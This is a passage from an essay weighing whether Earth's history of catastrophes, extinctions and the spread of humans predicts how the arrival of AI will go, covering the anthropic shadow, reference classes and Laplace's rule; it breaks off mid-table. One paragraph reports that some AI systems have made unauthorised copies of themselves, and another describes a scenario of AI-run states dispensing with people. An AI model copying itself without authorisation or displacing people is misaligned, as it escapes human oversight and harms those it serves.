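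He illustrated the point with a simple model of a single catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. The catastrophe happens in a given period with probability *P*, and the ancestors of the observers survive it with probability *Q*. Imagine 1,000 planets on which *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. On 500 of them nothing happens. The other 500 suffer the catastrophe, and observers later appear on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and only 50 of the 550 have a catastrophe in their past, which is about 9 per cent. In general:

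probability that survivors find a catastrophe in their past = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the catastrophe happens and the ancestors survive it. The bottom is the total chance that they survive, either because nothing happened (1 − P) or because the catastrophe happened and they survived it (PQ). In this example the true probability, 0.5, is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their records. The gap widens as catastrophes become deadlier. If a catastrophe always kills everyone, no survivor will find one in the past, however often it happens.

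A footnote in the same paper applies this reasoning to the benefits of catastrophes. Ćirković notes that any observer who learns enough palaeontology is "bound to find" that past catastrophes cleared enough room for new forms of life to evolve. This would be true even if such catastrophes were usually much rarer than Earth's record suggests. That is a problem for the clearance form of the argument. The asteroid made room for mammals, but any species able to study its past would find that events had left room for it, whether or not asteroids usually do any good.

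*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named and extended the idea. The anthropic shadow is the range of catastrophes that no one could find in their own past, because no one would be left to look. For example, we could never discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had struck Earth within the last million years. The paper concludes that the absence of a crater from such an impact does not show that these impacts are very unlikely.

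Ćirković and colleagues expected the problem to affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares, to the extent that scientists base those estimates on Earth's own record. Evidence from elsewhere, such as counts of exploding stars in other galaxies, is safer because our existence did not depend on what happened there. But for events certain to kill everyone, they wrote that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They listed artificial intelligence among the dangers that people create, and noted that we can seldom learn much about those dangers from the statistics of deep history.

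Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had made a similar claim about disasters that could destroy whole regions of space. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they warned against concluding that such disasters must be extremely rare because life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years. Instead, they used Earth's date of formation as evidence. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could prevent them from forming, but Earth formed fairly late.

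### Survival as evidence of safety

Ćirković's 1,000 planets show what survivors should expect to find in their record if they already know how dangerous catastrophes are. We have the opposite problem, since we know the record and want to work out the danger. Critics of the anthropic shadow think its defenders have confused these two problems.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an internet forum post, Toby Crisford explains the confusion with an example in which catastrophes kill no one. Suppose each catastrophe on a planet has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the underlying rate implies. By the reasoning above, they should raise their estimate of that rate. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, which is a reason to lower the estimate. The two effects cancel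 exactly, so once the inhabitants have counted their catastrophes, they can ignore the colour of the sky.

The same arithmetic applies if the catastrophes are deadly. Thomas imagines Jack, whose planet may suffer a supervolcanic eruption before each generation. Each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of ending all life. Jack belongs to the eleventh generation, and the rocks show one eruption in those eleven generations. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption before each generation is 1 in 11, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2, as it would be if he had to multiply that figure by 5.5.

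| What Jack knows | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived to the eleventh generation | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for "1 in 11" |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for "1 in 2" |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for "1 in 11" |

The anthropic shadow explains the middle row, where the record favours the more dangerous rate. But Jack also knows that life has survived for eleven generations, which would have been extremely lucky if eruptions came every other generation. Given both facts, he should favour 1 in 11 by 72 to 1. He would get the same answer if he ignored the danger to life and treated the eruptions as one head in eleven tosses of a possibly biased coin.

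Thomas compares the mistake to reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is. A negative result from a good test makes an illness less likely, but a patient who was almost certainly ill beforehand may well still be ill. Similarly, a record with one eruption is evidence for "1 in 2", but Jack's survival had already made that rate very unlikely.

Thomas argues that it does not matter by itself that Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past. He compares Jack with Jill, who lives safely on Mars and has studied Earth's history. Jill could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, but she has found the same single eruption as Jack, and she also knows that Earth is still inhabited. Their evidence about eruptions is the same, so Thomas thinks their conclusions should be too. On his view, people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have,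 even if they could not easily have had different evidence.

People who find the shadow convincing often have in mind something like a fishing net with six-inch holes, where a catch of large fish is almost no evidence about small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed it to hold every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond contains no small fish. Jack's existence is more like the net designed for the pond, because it depends on how dangerous the volcanoes have been.

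Crisford's other example involves two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random for a game of Russian roulette, pulls the trigger and survives. Crisford thinks the player should now be almost certain of having picked the safer gun. If survival could never count as evidence, the player would still have to consider both guns equally likely.

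In the comments, Jonas Moss at first defended the view that the player has learned nothing. Moss argued that a player can only ever observe survival, so any calculation has to take survival as given. Moss also distrusted intuition about probability puzzles because it so often misleads people. Crisford therefore asked what each of them would do in a second round. Someone who had learned nothing should be equally willing to keep the gun or swap it. But a player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always swaps has about one chance in 1,000, because swapping guarantees a turn with the deadlier gun.

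Moss accepted that it was incoherent to take survival for granted when learning about the guns but not when deciding what to do with them, and later withdrew the original argument. Moss was still uncomfortable pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence. That discomfort is understandable, but it does not change the odds in the second round.

### Which observers we might have been

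The cancellation can fail if there are many inhabited planets. Suppose there are so many planets like Jack's that some will reach an eleventh generation whether eruptions are common or rare. Jack could then regard himself as a random pick from the eleventh-generation observers on all planets. Such observers would exist either way, so he could learn nothing about the eruption rate from having survived that long. Only the middle row of the table would be left, and the anthropic shadow would be real.

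This depends on choosing exactly that group. If Jack regards himself as a random member of a wider group, such as everyone who ever lives on any of these planets, his survival counts as evidence again. The separate and much-disputed "doomsday argument" also returns, which holds that humanity's future is probably short because otherwise we would be living unusually early in its history. It is also hard to say which aliens live at "the same point in history" as we do. They might have planets as old as Earth, or have had language for as long as we have. Bostrom, who helped name the anthropic shadow, had argued in an earlier book that scientists should trust such conclusions only when they do not depend much on the choice of group. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails this test.

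Another rule for such problems, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible worlds with more observers in them. An eruption chance of 1 in 11 leaves about 281 times as many planets with an eleventh generation as a chance of 1 in 2 does. This weighting restores exactly the evidence in the table's top row, so the shadow disappears again. But the assumption has strange results of its own, such as making us nearly certain, before any astronomer had looked, that the universe is enormous or infinite.

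Thomas prefers to avoid these choices. He starts from the ordinary principle that someone who knows the chance of an event should expect it with that probability, and he does not adjust this principle for how many people the event would leave alive. He admits that philosophers disagree about this. *How to Select Observers* (2020) finds that different assumptions can completely change the size of these effects, and argues that anyone who invokes or dismisses them should state their assumptions in full. *Antropocentric Bias* criticizes the whole approach more strongly, arguing that it has lost touch with selection effects as statisticians understand them.

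The critics have the better case about Earth's own dangers, because the anthropic shadow appears only if we count ourselves among a very particular group of observers. Their reply also weakens Ćirković's footnote. If our existence can be evidence that catastrophes are rare, it can also be evidence that they often make room for creatures like us. It is less clear how far such evidence applies to other planets, because Earth may have survived by being safer than most, as the more successful planets in Tyrrell's simulations usually were.

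Even if the critics are right about the anthropic shadow, the fourth premise remains doubtful, because optimists can still choose their examples selectively. Someone who starts with humans and works backwards to the asteroid and the rise of oxygen has chosen those upheavals for their results, just as David chose his centenarians for their age. The remedy is to list all the large upheavals first and then see what followed each one. Hoyal Cuthill and her co-authors did something close to this with the fossil record and found only a weak connection between the largest extinctions and the largest bursts of new species.

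### Survival, approval and the fate of incumbents

Selection effects distort some of the conclusions optimists draw from past upheavals more than others. The dispute over the anthropic shadow concerns the conclusion that life survives. Suppose life has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each great upheaval on a cheerful view, and a 50 per cent chance on a gloomy one. If the Big Five mass extinctions were independent trials, which is a generous assumption, life would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five on the cheerful view and a 3 per cent chance on the gloomy one. The likelihood ratio would be about 19 in favour of the cheerful view. If we had to take our existence as given, the ratio would be 1. The dispute is over which ratio to use, and the critics' arguments support using 19.

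The inheritors' approval of an upheaval is probably only weak evidence that it was good. Suppose we agree on how to measure whether an upheaval was good or bad on balance, and we hear from inheritors who are able to judge the one that produced them. Perhaps 98 per cent of them would approve of a good upheaval and 93 per cent of a bad one. These numbers are invented, but I put them close together because people tend to approve of whatever produced them, and those whom the upheaval killed or prevented from being born cannot give an opinion. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98/0.93, or about 1.05, so an inheritor's approval would raise someone's confidence that the upheaval was good from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent.

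The critics' argument about survival does not help here, because Jill on Mars would also learn very little from hearing that people on Earth were pleased with their history. She might learn something from the existence of people on Earth, but she has already counted that as evidence about survival. She would learn more from hearing that they regretted their history. With the same invented numbers, 2 per cent of inheritors would regret a good upheaval and 7 per cent a bad one, so regret would favour the view that the upheaval was bad by 3.5 to 1.

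Even if approval is weak evidence that an upheaval was good, that is no reason to think the upheaval was bad. Someone who had other reasons to put the chance of a good AI transition at 70 per cent, or at 20, would keep that estimate. The anthropic shadow doesn't justify pessimism in general either. If Thomas is right, pessimists can't multiply the risks estimated from the historical record by 5.5 merely because they survived.

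We know much more about the incumbents because those that lost left fossils. If we traced only the ancestors of living mammals back 66 million years, every line we found would have survived the asteroid. The fossil record also includes the lines that died out, which far outnumbered the survivors in western North America.

Suppose a palaeontologist picks ten species at random from those living before an extinction and finds that nine of them disappeared. If each species had an 80 per cent chance of surviving, this result would occur about four times in a million. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would occur 39 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 95,000 to 1 in favour of the lower chance. In practice the ratio would be smaller, because related species tend to survive or die out together, but the sample would still be far stronger evidence than anything we could learn from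 asking the inheritors.

Our existence hardly biases this count. It required at least one line of mammals to survive the asteroid, but it did not require most of the others to die. Any selection bias probably makes extinctions look less harmful to incumbents than they usually are, because nobody would exist to study the very worst ones. Gaps in the fossil record are a bigger problem, particularly for the microbes that lived when oxygen rose.

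### How safe humans have been from nature

Humanity's own record of survival gives optimists some of their best evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to estimate the risk from all natural causes together, including any that scientists have not thought of. They assumed that the risk had been roughly constant. If *μ* is the yearly rate of extinction, the chance that a species lasts *t* years is

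e^(−μt)

They took 200,000 years as a cautious figure for the age of our species. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10 per cent, so they considered the true risk likely to be below that too. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to a little over 0.1 per cent a century. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, has existed for about 2 million years, which suggests a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000.

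They worried that an observation selection effect might have made these figures too low. If people need a long time to develop language and science, anyone able to do the calculation will have a long history behind them. The three researchers therefore tried several models of how long this development takes. In the simplest, the crucial step could happen by chance at any time. Even if this step was extremely unlikely in any given year, the limits on the yearly risk rose by less than a factor of two. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that survived to do science would mostly be those that reached it early and so had a short history behind them, whereas humans have a long one.

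The bias became severe only when they assumed that science must take a nearly fixed time to develop, with almost no chance of arriving early. They found this implausible because the pace of development seems to have varied a great deal. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Thomas thinks no correction was necessary even in the fixed-time model. If science needs 200,000 years of preparation, the fact that we have science shows that humanity survived that long, which is itself evidence that the risk was low. Despite disagreeing about the method, the two sides reach nearly the same bound.

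Other evidence supports this. The typical extinction rate for a mammal species is no more than about 1.8 per million years, and one of our relatives, *Homo erectus*, lasted over 1.7 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked for signs that humans narrowly survived the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which Ćirković had used as an example of a near-extinction. They found that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most of the other great apes showed no sign of a population collapse at the time.

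This is a solid reason for optimism about asteroids and volcanoes, but not about AI, which did not exist during the 200,000 years in question. The 2019 paper offers no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face, and it names artificial general intelligence as a possible one. To show how quickly a new technology can push extinction risk above the natural limit, it cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the most cautious limit on the yearly risk from nature.

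Our ancestors probably drove some of the other human species to extinction. Those species had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, but that did not protect them from a new competitor.

### Was intelligence a long shot?

Selection effects also matter when judging whether histories like ours are typical. The physicist Brandon Carter began this dispute in 1983 with a puzzle about timing, which *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and in about another billion the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. Evolution and the ageing of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time.

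If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then run out of time before producing observers, and the few that succeeded would be those where several improbable steps happened unusually fast. Observers on those planets would still tend to evolve late in the time available, as we did.

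*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the dates of up to four evolutionary steps to estimate how long each usually takes. The steps are the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. The calculation adjusts for the fact that observers can exist only where every step happened in time.

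With this adjustment, the dates can rule out very fast steps but not very slow ones. Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average, which gives it about a 5 per cent chance of happening within 5 billion years. If it takes 10,000 billion years, the chance is about 0.05 per cent. In both cases, on the planets where the step does happen within 5 billion years, it is about equally likely to happen early or late in that period. Observers there can therefore learn almost nothing from its date about whether the step is slow or extremely slow.

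When the model included three or four steps, about 99 per cent of the probability went to cases in which a planet like Earth had less than a 1 per cent chance of completing them. This result depends heavily on the researchers' prior assumption that average waiting times could be as long as 10 billion billion years, a range they allowed because nobody knows how hard the steps are. They accept that a much lower limit would change the result, but they consider such a limit unrealistic. They also acknowledge that the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to universes where intelligent life is common, would greatly undermine their result. Their adjustment takes our existence as given, as defenders of the anthropic shadow do. This is easier to justify here, because in a large enough universe some planet would produce observers even if the odds on each were tiny.

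In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and three colleagues argue that there may have been no improbable steps. Humans may have evolved late because Earth was not habitable for them earlier. People can live permanently only where the air holds more than about half its present oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Animals and cells with a nucleus also needed oxygen, though less of it. In this account, each step followed fairly predictably once conditions allowed, and oxygen may have needed only time to build up once microbes began producing it.

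Biologists often assume that an evolutionary step is improbable if it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first lineage to take the step may have kept later ones out by filling the available niches, or other lineages may have taken it too and then died out without leaving recognisable traces. They illustrate the second possibility with *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, over 900 million years after the ancestors of plants had done the same. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice. Survivorship bias can therefore make a common event look rare, which in this case supports the optimists' argument.

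Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen. Intelligent life had better prospects in that version, but they still could not rule out extremely long odds. Observations could help settle the disagreement. Finding a second, independent origin of life would show that at least the origin of life is not extraordinarily rare. If Mills and colleagues are right, astronomers should also find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

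Such a discovery would make Earth's history look more typical and give some support to the third and fourth premises. But it would be evidence about how often planets become suitable for intelligent life. To learn what usually happens to an intelligent species after it builds something more intelligent than itself, astronomers would have to find planets where a species had already done this, including some where the species no longer existed.

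## Forecasting by comparison: which past events resemble the arrival of AI

The fifth premise of the argument from evolutionary history is that the arrival of AI resembles past upheavals in the respects that made them turn out as they did. A standard way to forecast from such resemblances is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases whose record is used to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new one. For example, someone who wants to know how long her new kitchen will take will usually get a better estimate by asking how long other people's kitchens took than by imagining each step of her own. This works for kitchens because people agree on what counts as one, but they don't agree on what kind of event the arrival of AI is.

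### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*. In his example, nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. These figures could both be true, which leaves it unclear whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help, but Smith's age, diet and family history may matter too. If we keep adding details, we end up with a class that contains only Smith, and we have no record of past cases to use.

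Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, recommended basing a forecast on the narrowest class of events for which reliable statistics exist. This advice often fails to pick out a single class. There may be good figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen and for fifty-year-olds with tuberculosis, but none for fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis. The narrowest class that includes the arrival of AI contains only that event, whose outcome we are trying to forecast.

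In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every main account of probability has a version of this problem, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. Those who count equally possible cases must decide how to divide up the possibilities. Those who treat probability as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis must decide which evidence to include. Those who treat it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result must decide which features belong to the set-up. People who treat it as personal confidence can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then they can't explain why anyone should be guided by the resulting numbers.

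Hájek concludes that a probability is always relative to some condition. Smith has one chance of doing well in Madeira as an Englishman and another as a patient, and there is no further fact about what his chance is. Hájek may be right about what probability is, but Smith still has to choose which chance to use when deciding whether to go.

Statisticians can reduce the problem when they make many predictions. An insurer with a million customers can try different ways of grouping them and keep the one that forecasts best. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and the arrival of AI is an individual case.

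### What Laplace's rule says about the next upheaval

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for forecasting from a short record. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will succeed next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula treats every possible success rate as equally likely before the first trial. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so even an unbroken run of successes never produces a forecast of 100 per cent. The table applies the formula to the optimists' favourite examples.

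| Past cases | What counts as a success | Record | Forecast for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five mass extinctions | Life continued | 5 of 5 | 6/7, or 86% |
| Big Five mass extinctions | Most species survived | 0 of 5 | 1/7, or 14% |
| Eight major transitions | Life continued | 8 of 8 | 9/10, or 90% |

The forecasts of 86 and 14 per cent come from the same five extinctions. They are consistent, because life can continue while most species die, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of the record. The scoring is also open to dispute. In the raw counts of fossil species lost in a single million-year window, two of the five extinctions killed fewer than half. Using those counts, the record for "most species survived" is 2 of 5, and the forecast rises from 14 to 43 per cent (3/7).

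An optimist can make the forecast almost as high as she likes by dividing history into shorter periods. Life has lasted about 3,500 million years. If each million years counts as a trial, the rule gives life a 3,501/3,502 chance of surviving the next one. The 9/10 for the transitions is not very informative either, because if a change had ended all life, nobody would be here to count it.

The rule also assumes that the old cases and the new one have the same unknown success rate. That is reasonable for repeated tosses of one coin, but for AI it amounts to assuming the fifth premise, so the resulting number can't be evidence for that premise.

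### The arrival of a more capable competitor

Pessimists usually prefer a different reference class, in which a more capable competitor arrives among species that have never met anything like it. Their main example is the arrival of humans. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the losses of large mammals on each continent between about 52,000 and 9,000 BC. The figures cover genera of mammals weighing more than 44 kilograms, including some that disappeared from one continent but survived on another.

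| Region | Genera of large mammals lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% |

The largest animals fared worst. Only 11 of 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more survived, according to a review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024), which concluded that our species was the main cause. Large animals had already survived many ice ages, which counts against the rival explanation, climate change. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for some 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through severe changes of climate, and disappeared from both only about 10,000 years ago.

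The timing also suggests that people caused the extinctions, which came tens of thousands of years apart on different continents. Where no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the time our species arrived. Researchers can track the number of large plant-eaters in a place by counting the spores of fungi that grow on dung. In parts of Australia and North America, the spores became scarce while the climate was fairly stable.

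Not everyone agrees. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, estimated past populations in North America from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. They found that large animal populations rose and fell with the climate and showed no relationship to human population. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used the same data and found that hunting fitted three cases and climate five. Critics objected that no accurate measure of population exists for the crucial period, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) defended their result.

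The evidence from Australia is thinner. Nobody has found a site there where people killed the extinct giant animals, and *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* suggests that a handful of securely dated fossils could shift the debate in either direction. According to *Australia's First Peoples*, people probably made a cut in an extinct kangaroo's leg bone after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils. Archaeologists once took the cut as a sign of butchery. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* also calls the South American evidence inconclusive.

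These are good reasons for caution about particular places. They weaken the worldwide case less, because a climatic explanation has to account for losses that happened at different times, in every kind of climate, and mostly among large animals. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* offers a partial explanation for why most were large, since small mammals get rid of heat more easily. But the large animals had survived earlier warm periods.

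Species that survived could also have suffered heavy losses. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 large animal species alive today to reconstruct their past numbers, and found declines in 91 per cent of them. It estimated that the total number of large animals has fallen by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years, and found that the spread of humans explains the declines better than climate does.

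### What Africa's milder losses mean

Africa's animals evolved alongside humans, and the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* cites this as a reason for some hope, since people might likewise adapt to AI as it develops. It also mentions dogs, which have benefited from partnering with a more capable species.

However, African animals had hundreds of thousands of years or more to adapt, and a recent study makes their example harder to interpret. In *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026) studied 396 species of hoofed mammals and their relatives, including elephants, spanning 23 million years. Africa's giants began to decline long before any human ancestor could have hunted them, mainly because few new species of giant evolved. In some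 groups, even fewer evolved as the continent dried out. Africa may therefore have lost few giants recently partly because it had fewer left.

The same study found that larger species normally die out at lower rates than smaller ones. This makes the heavy losses of large animals elsewhere look even more unusual, which fits the view that people caused them.

Dogs are an awkward example for optimists because humans chose which dogs would breed. Wolves, which stayed independent, lost much of their range to people. If AI looked after us as we look after dogs, the outcome would satisfy the version of the argument that claims only that humans will persist, but many people would not want it.

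Pessimists, for their part, have to explain why so many species survived the arrival of humans. Plants, insects and small vertebrates suffered few extinctions on the continents. Mammoths died out because people hunted them for food and they bred too slowly to replace their losses. We also breed slowly, but there are more than eight billion of us, spread over every continent, and AI has no need to hunt us for food. Most of the animals in this comparison were also prey, so humans were their predators more than their competitors.

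### The disappearance of other human species

Other humans were closer to being our competitors, because they made tools, hunted some of the same animals and lived in some of the same places. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 years ago and probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after modern humans arrived. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed explanations into four groups, more than one of which could be true: the ordinary hazards of a small population, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding with them.

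*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that Neanderthal numbers fell while suitable territory stayed the same or grew, so a simple loss of habitat does not explain the decline. It reports no solid evidence of direct fighting between Neanderthals and modern humans, but suggests that modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best places merely by living there. Another proposed cause is a buildup of harmful mutations in small Neanderthal populations, but *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* found no significant increase in such mutations from early to late Neanderthals.

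The record in Southeast Asia is more mixed. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* gives the last known dates for three species. *Homo erectus* was still living on Java between 117,000 and 108,000 years ago, *Homo floresiensis* lived on Flores between 100,000 and 60,000 years ago, and *Homo luzonensis* lived in the Philippines about 67,000 years ago. Our World in Data's estimates for the arrival of modern humans in the region range from 73,000 to 44,000 years ago. On those dates, modern humans could have met *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*, but *Homo erectus* may have died out before they arrived.

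A commenter on the forum post counts perhaps a dozen species of upright, sociable apes over the past several million years and notes that only ours is left. We can't tell from this count how many of the others our species eliminated, and some disappeared long before we existed. Neanderthals are probably the closest precedent in nature for a group of intelligent beings that met a more capable one. Many people today carry a little Neanderthal DNA, but the Neanderthals themselves are extinct, and researchers still don't know why.

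### Could AI drive out humans in any of the known ways?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered whether AI could drive humans to extinction the way one species does another. They identified three ways this happens: a species can compete for the same resources, hunt or consume the other, or change the environment so that the other can't live in it. They argued that none applied to AI, because people supplied its energy, chips and networks, AI could not physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate was small and under human control.

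They also denied that intelligence decides such contests. In the Devonian period, the spread of land plants may have helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out many animals more intelligent than plants. They acknowledged that humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction, though Agüera y Arcas came close to denying this elsewhere that year.

Much of their case still holds in late 2026. They said AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, cable-laying and the supply chains connecting them all ran automatically. None of these industries does so today. They also expected each step towards full automation to be visible, giving people a chance to intervene.

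Other parts are less convincing now. They thought robotics was unlikely to keep pace with AI because physical machines can't be copied or improved as quickly as software. General-purpose AI models can now help control robots, so progress in one field carries over to the other more easily than it did in 2023. AI agents also carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some systems have made unauthorised copies of themselves, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry noted in their reply to Boudry.

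Competition for resources is also a closer comparison than it used to be, because data centres use land and electricity. For now, the competition is between groups of people, some of whom own AI systems. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, describes how it could get worse. In its scenario, two states are run by AI, and people no longer contribute to their economies. One state spends heavily on its people's comfort, while the other spends more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may conquer the first, and it might eventually dispense with its own people too. This could happen even if neither state was hostile to humans at the start.

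The three ways leave out disease. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt includes new pathogens among the causes of extinction, and he thinks AI might make them faster to design. People could use AI to design pathogens even if the AI itself had no goal of harming anyone.

Steinhardt and Richards's group agree that it matters whether one species depends on another. Predators seldom exterminate their prey, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, because they need them to survive. But Steinhardt argues that humans could hunt some animals to extinction because we had other things to eat. In general, a species that wipes out another must be able to reproduce without it, and AI cannot yet reproduce without humans.

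Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to protect us because we would be as fundamental to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend. People depend on plants, yet we have cleared a large share of the world's forests and driven some plant species to extinction. We need plants in general, but a particular forest was often worth more to someone as farmland. An AI that needed people to run its mines and power stations would have a reason to protect those people, but not necessarily everyone else.

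### Rates of human catastrophe

Steinhardt also looked for a reference class in human history. He collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the people then alive, and found 85. Eleven events since 1500, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, each killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within ten years. That is about a 2 per cent chance of such an event per year.

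For worse events, he fitted a curve in which the rate falls in proportion to the death toll:

yearly rate ≈ 0.0002 / share of humanity killed

An event that kills 1 per cent of humanity then has a yearly chance of 2 per cent, and one that kills 10 per cent has a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent. Over 25 years, the chance of an event that kills 10 per cent is about 5 per cent. Steinhardt personally expects AI to add another 10 percentage points.

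The curve can't apply to human extinction. For an event that kills 100 per cent of people, it would give a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, and at that rate our species would have had less than one chance in a million billion of lasting 200,000 years. Steinhardt does not extend the curve that far. His rates help us judge the danger of very large disasters, but even the worst events they are based on left most of humanity alive.

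He also considers the class of new technologies, which favours optimism. None of the many technologies people have invented has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, although technology has made wars deadlier. He therefore thinks that being a new technology is not enough to make AI dangerous. He worries about AI because it shares properties with epidemics, invasive species and armies. It can copy itself, it adapts quickly, humans have not adapted to it, and large numbers of AI systems may learn to coordinate better than people do.

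### One species or many?

On an internet forum, one writer argued from mass extinctions and the fall of empires that humanity was more likely to decline slowly than to disappear suddenly. A commenter replied that extinctions of single species are a better comparison. A mass extinction consists of many separate extinctions, so none of them can take longer than the whole, and most must be much quicker. The commenter recalled that the numbers of whales, elephants and rhinoceroses plunged after people arrived or invented better ways to hunt.

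This is a good argument about speed, but it doesn't determine which single species to compare us with. The table shows how much the choice of species changes the estimated chance that one group survives. Where there is a count of survivors, Laplace's rule gives that chance.

| Reference class | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| A species in one of the Big Five, using the familiar loss estimates | About 20% |
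| A plant-eater of a tonne or more during the spread of modern humans (11 of 57 survived) | 20% |
| A genus of large mammals in Australia over the same period (2 of 16) | 17% |
| A genus of large mammals in Africa over the same period (38 of 48) | 78% |
| Any species in an ordinary century, at one extinction per million years | 99.99% |

Every row concerns the survival of a species or genus, yet the figures range from 17 per cent to nearly 100. Averaging them would not help, because the result would depend on how many classes with low or high figures were included. It makes more sense to ask what caused the differences and whether those causes are present in the case of AI.

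### Comparing AI with past upheavals

Four features probably affected how past upheavals turned out: how fast they happened, whether anyone designed the newcomer, whether it depended on the incumbents, and whether the incumbents could foresee its arrival and respond.

| Event | Speed | Designed? | Did the newcomer depend on the incumbents? | Could the incumbents foresee it and choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
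| Rise of oxygen | Up to hundreds of millions of years | No | No | No |
| Asteroid impact | Deadly cold within years | No | No | No |
| Origin of mitochondria | Unknown, probably many generations | No | Yes, and the dependence became mutual | No |
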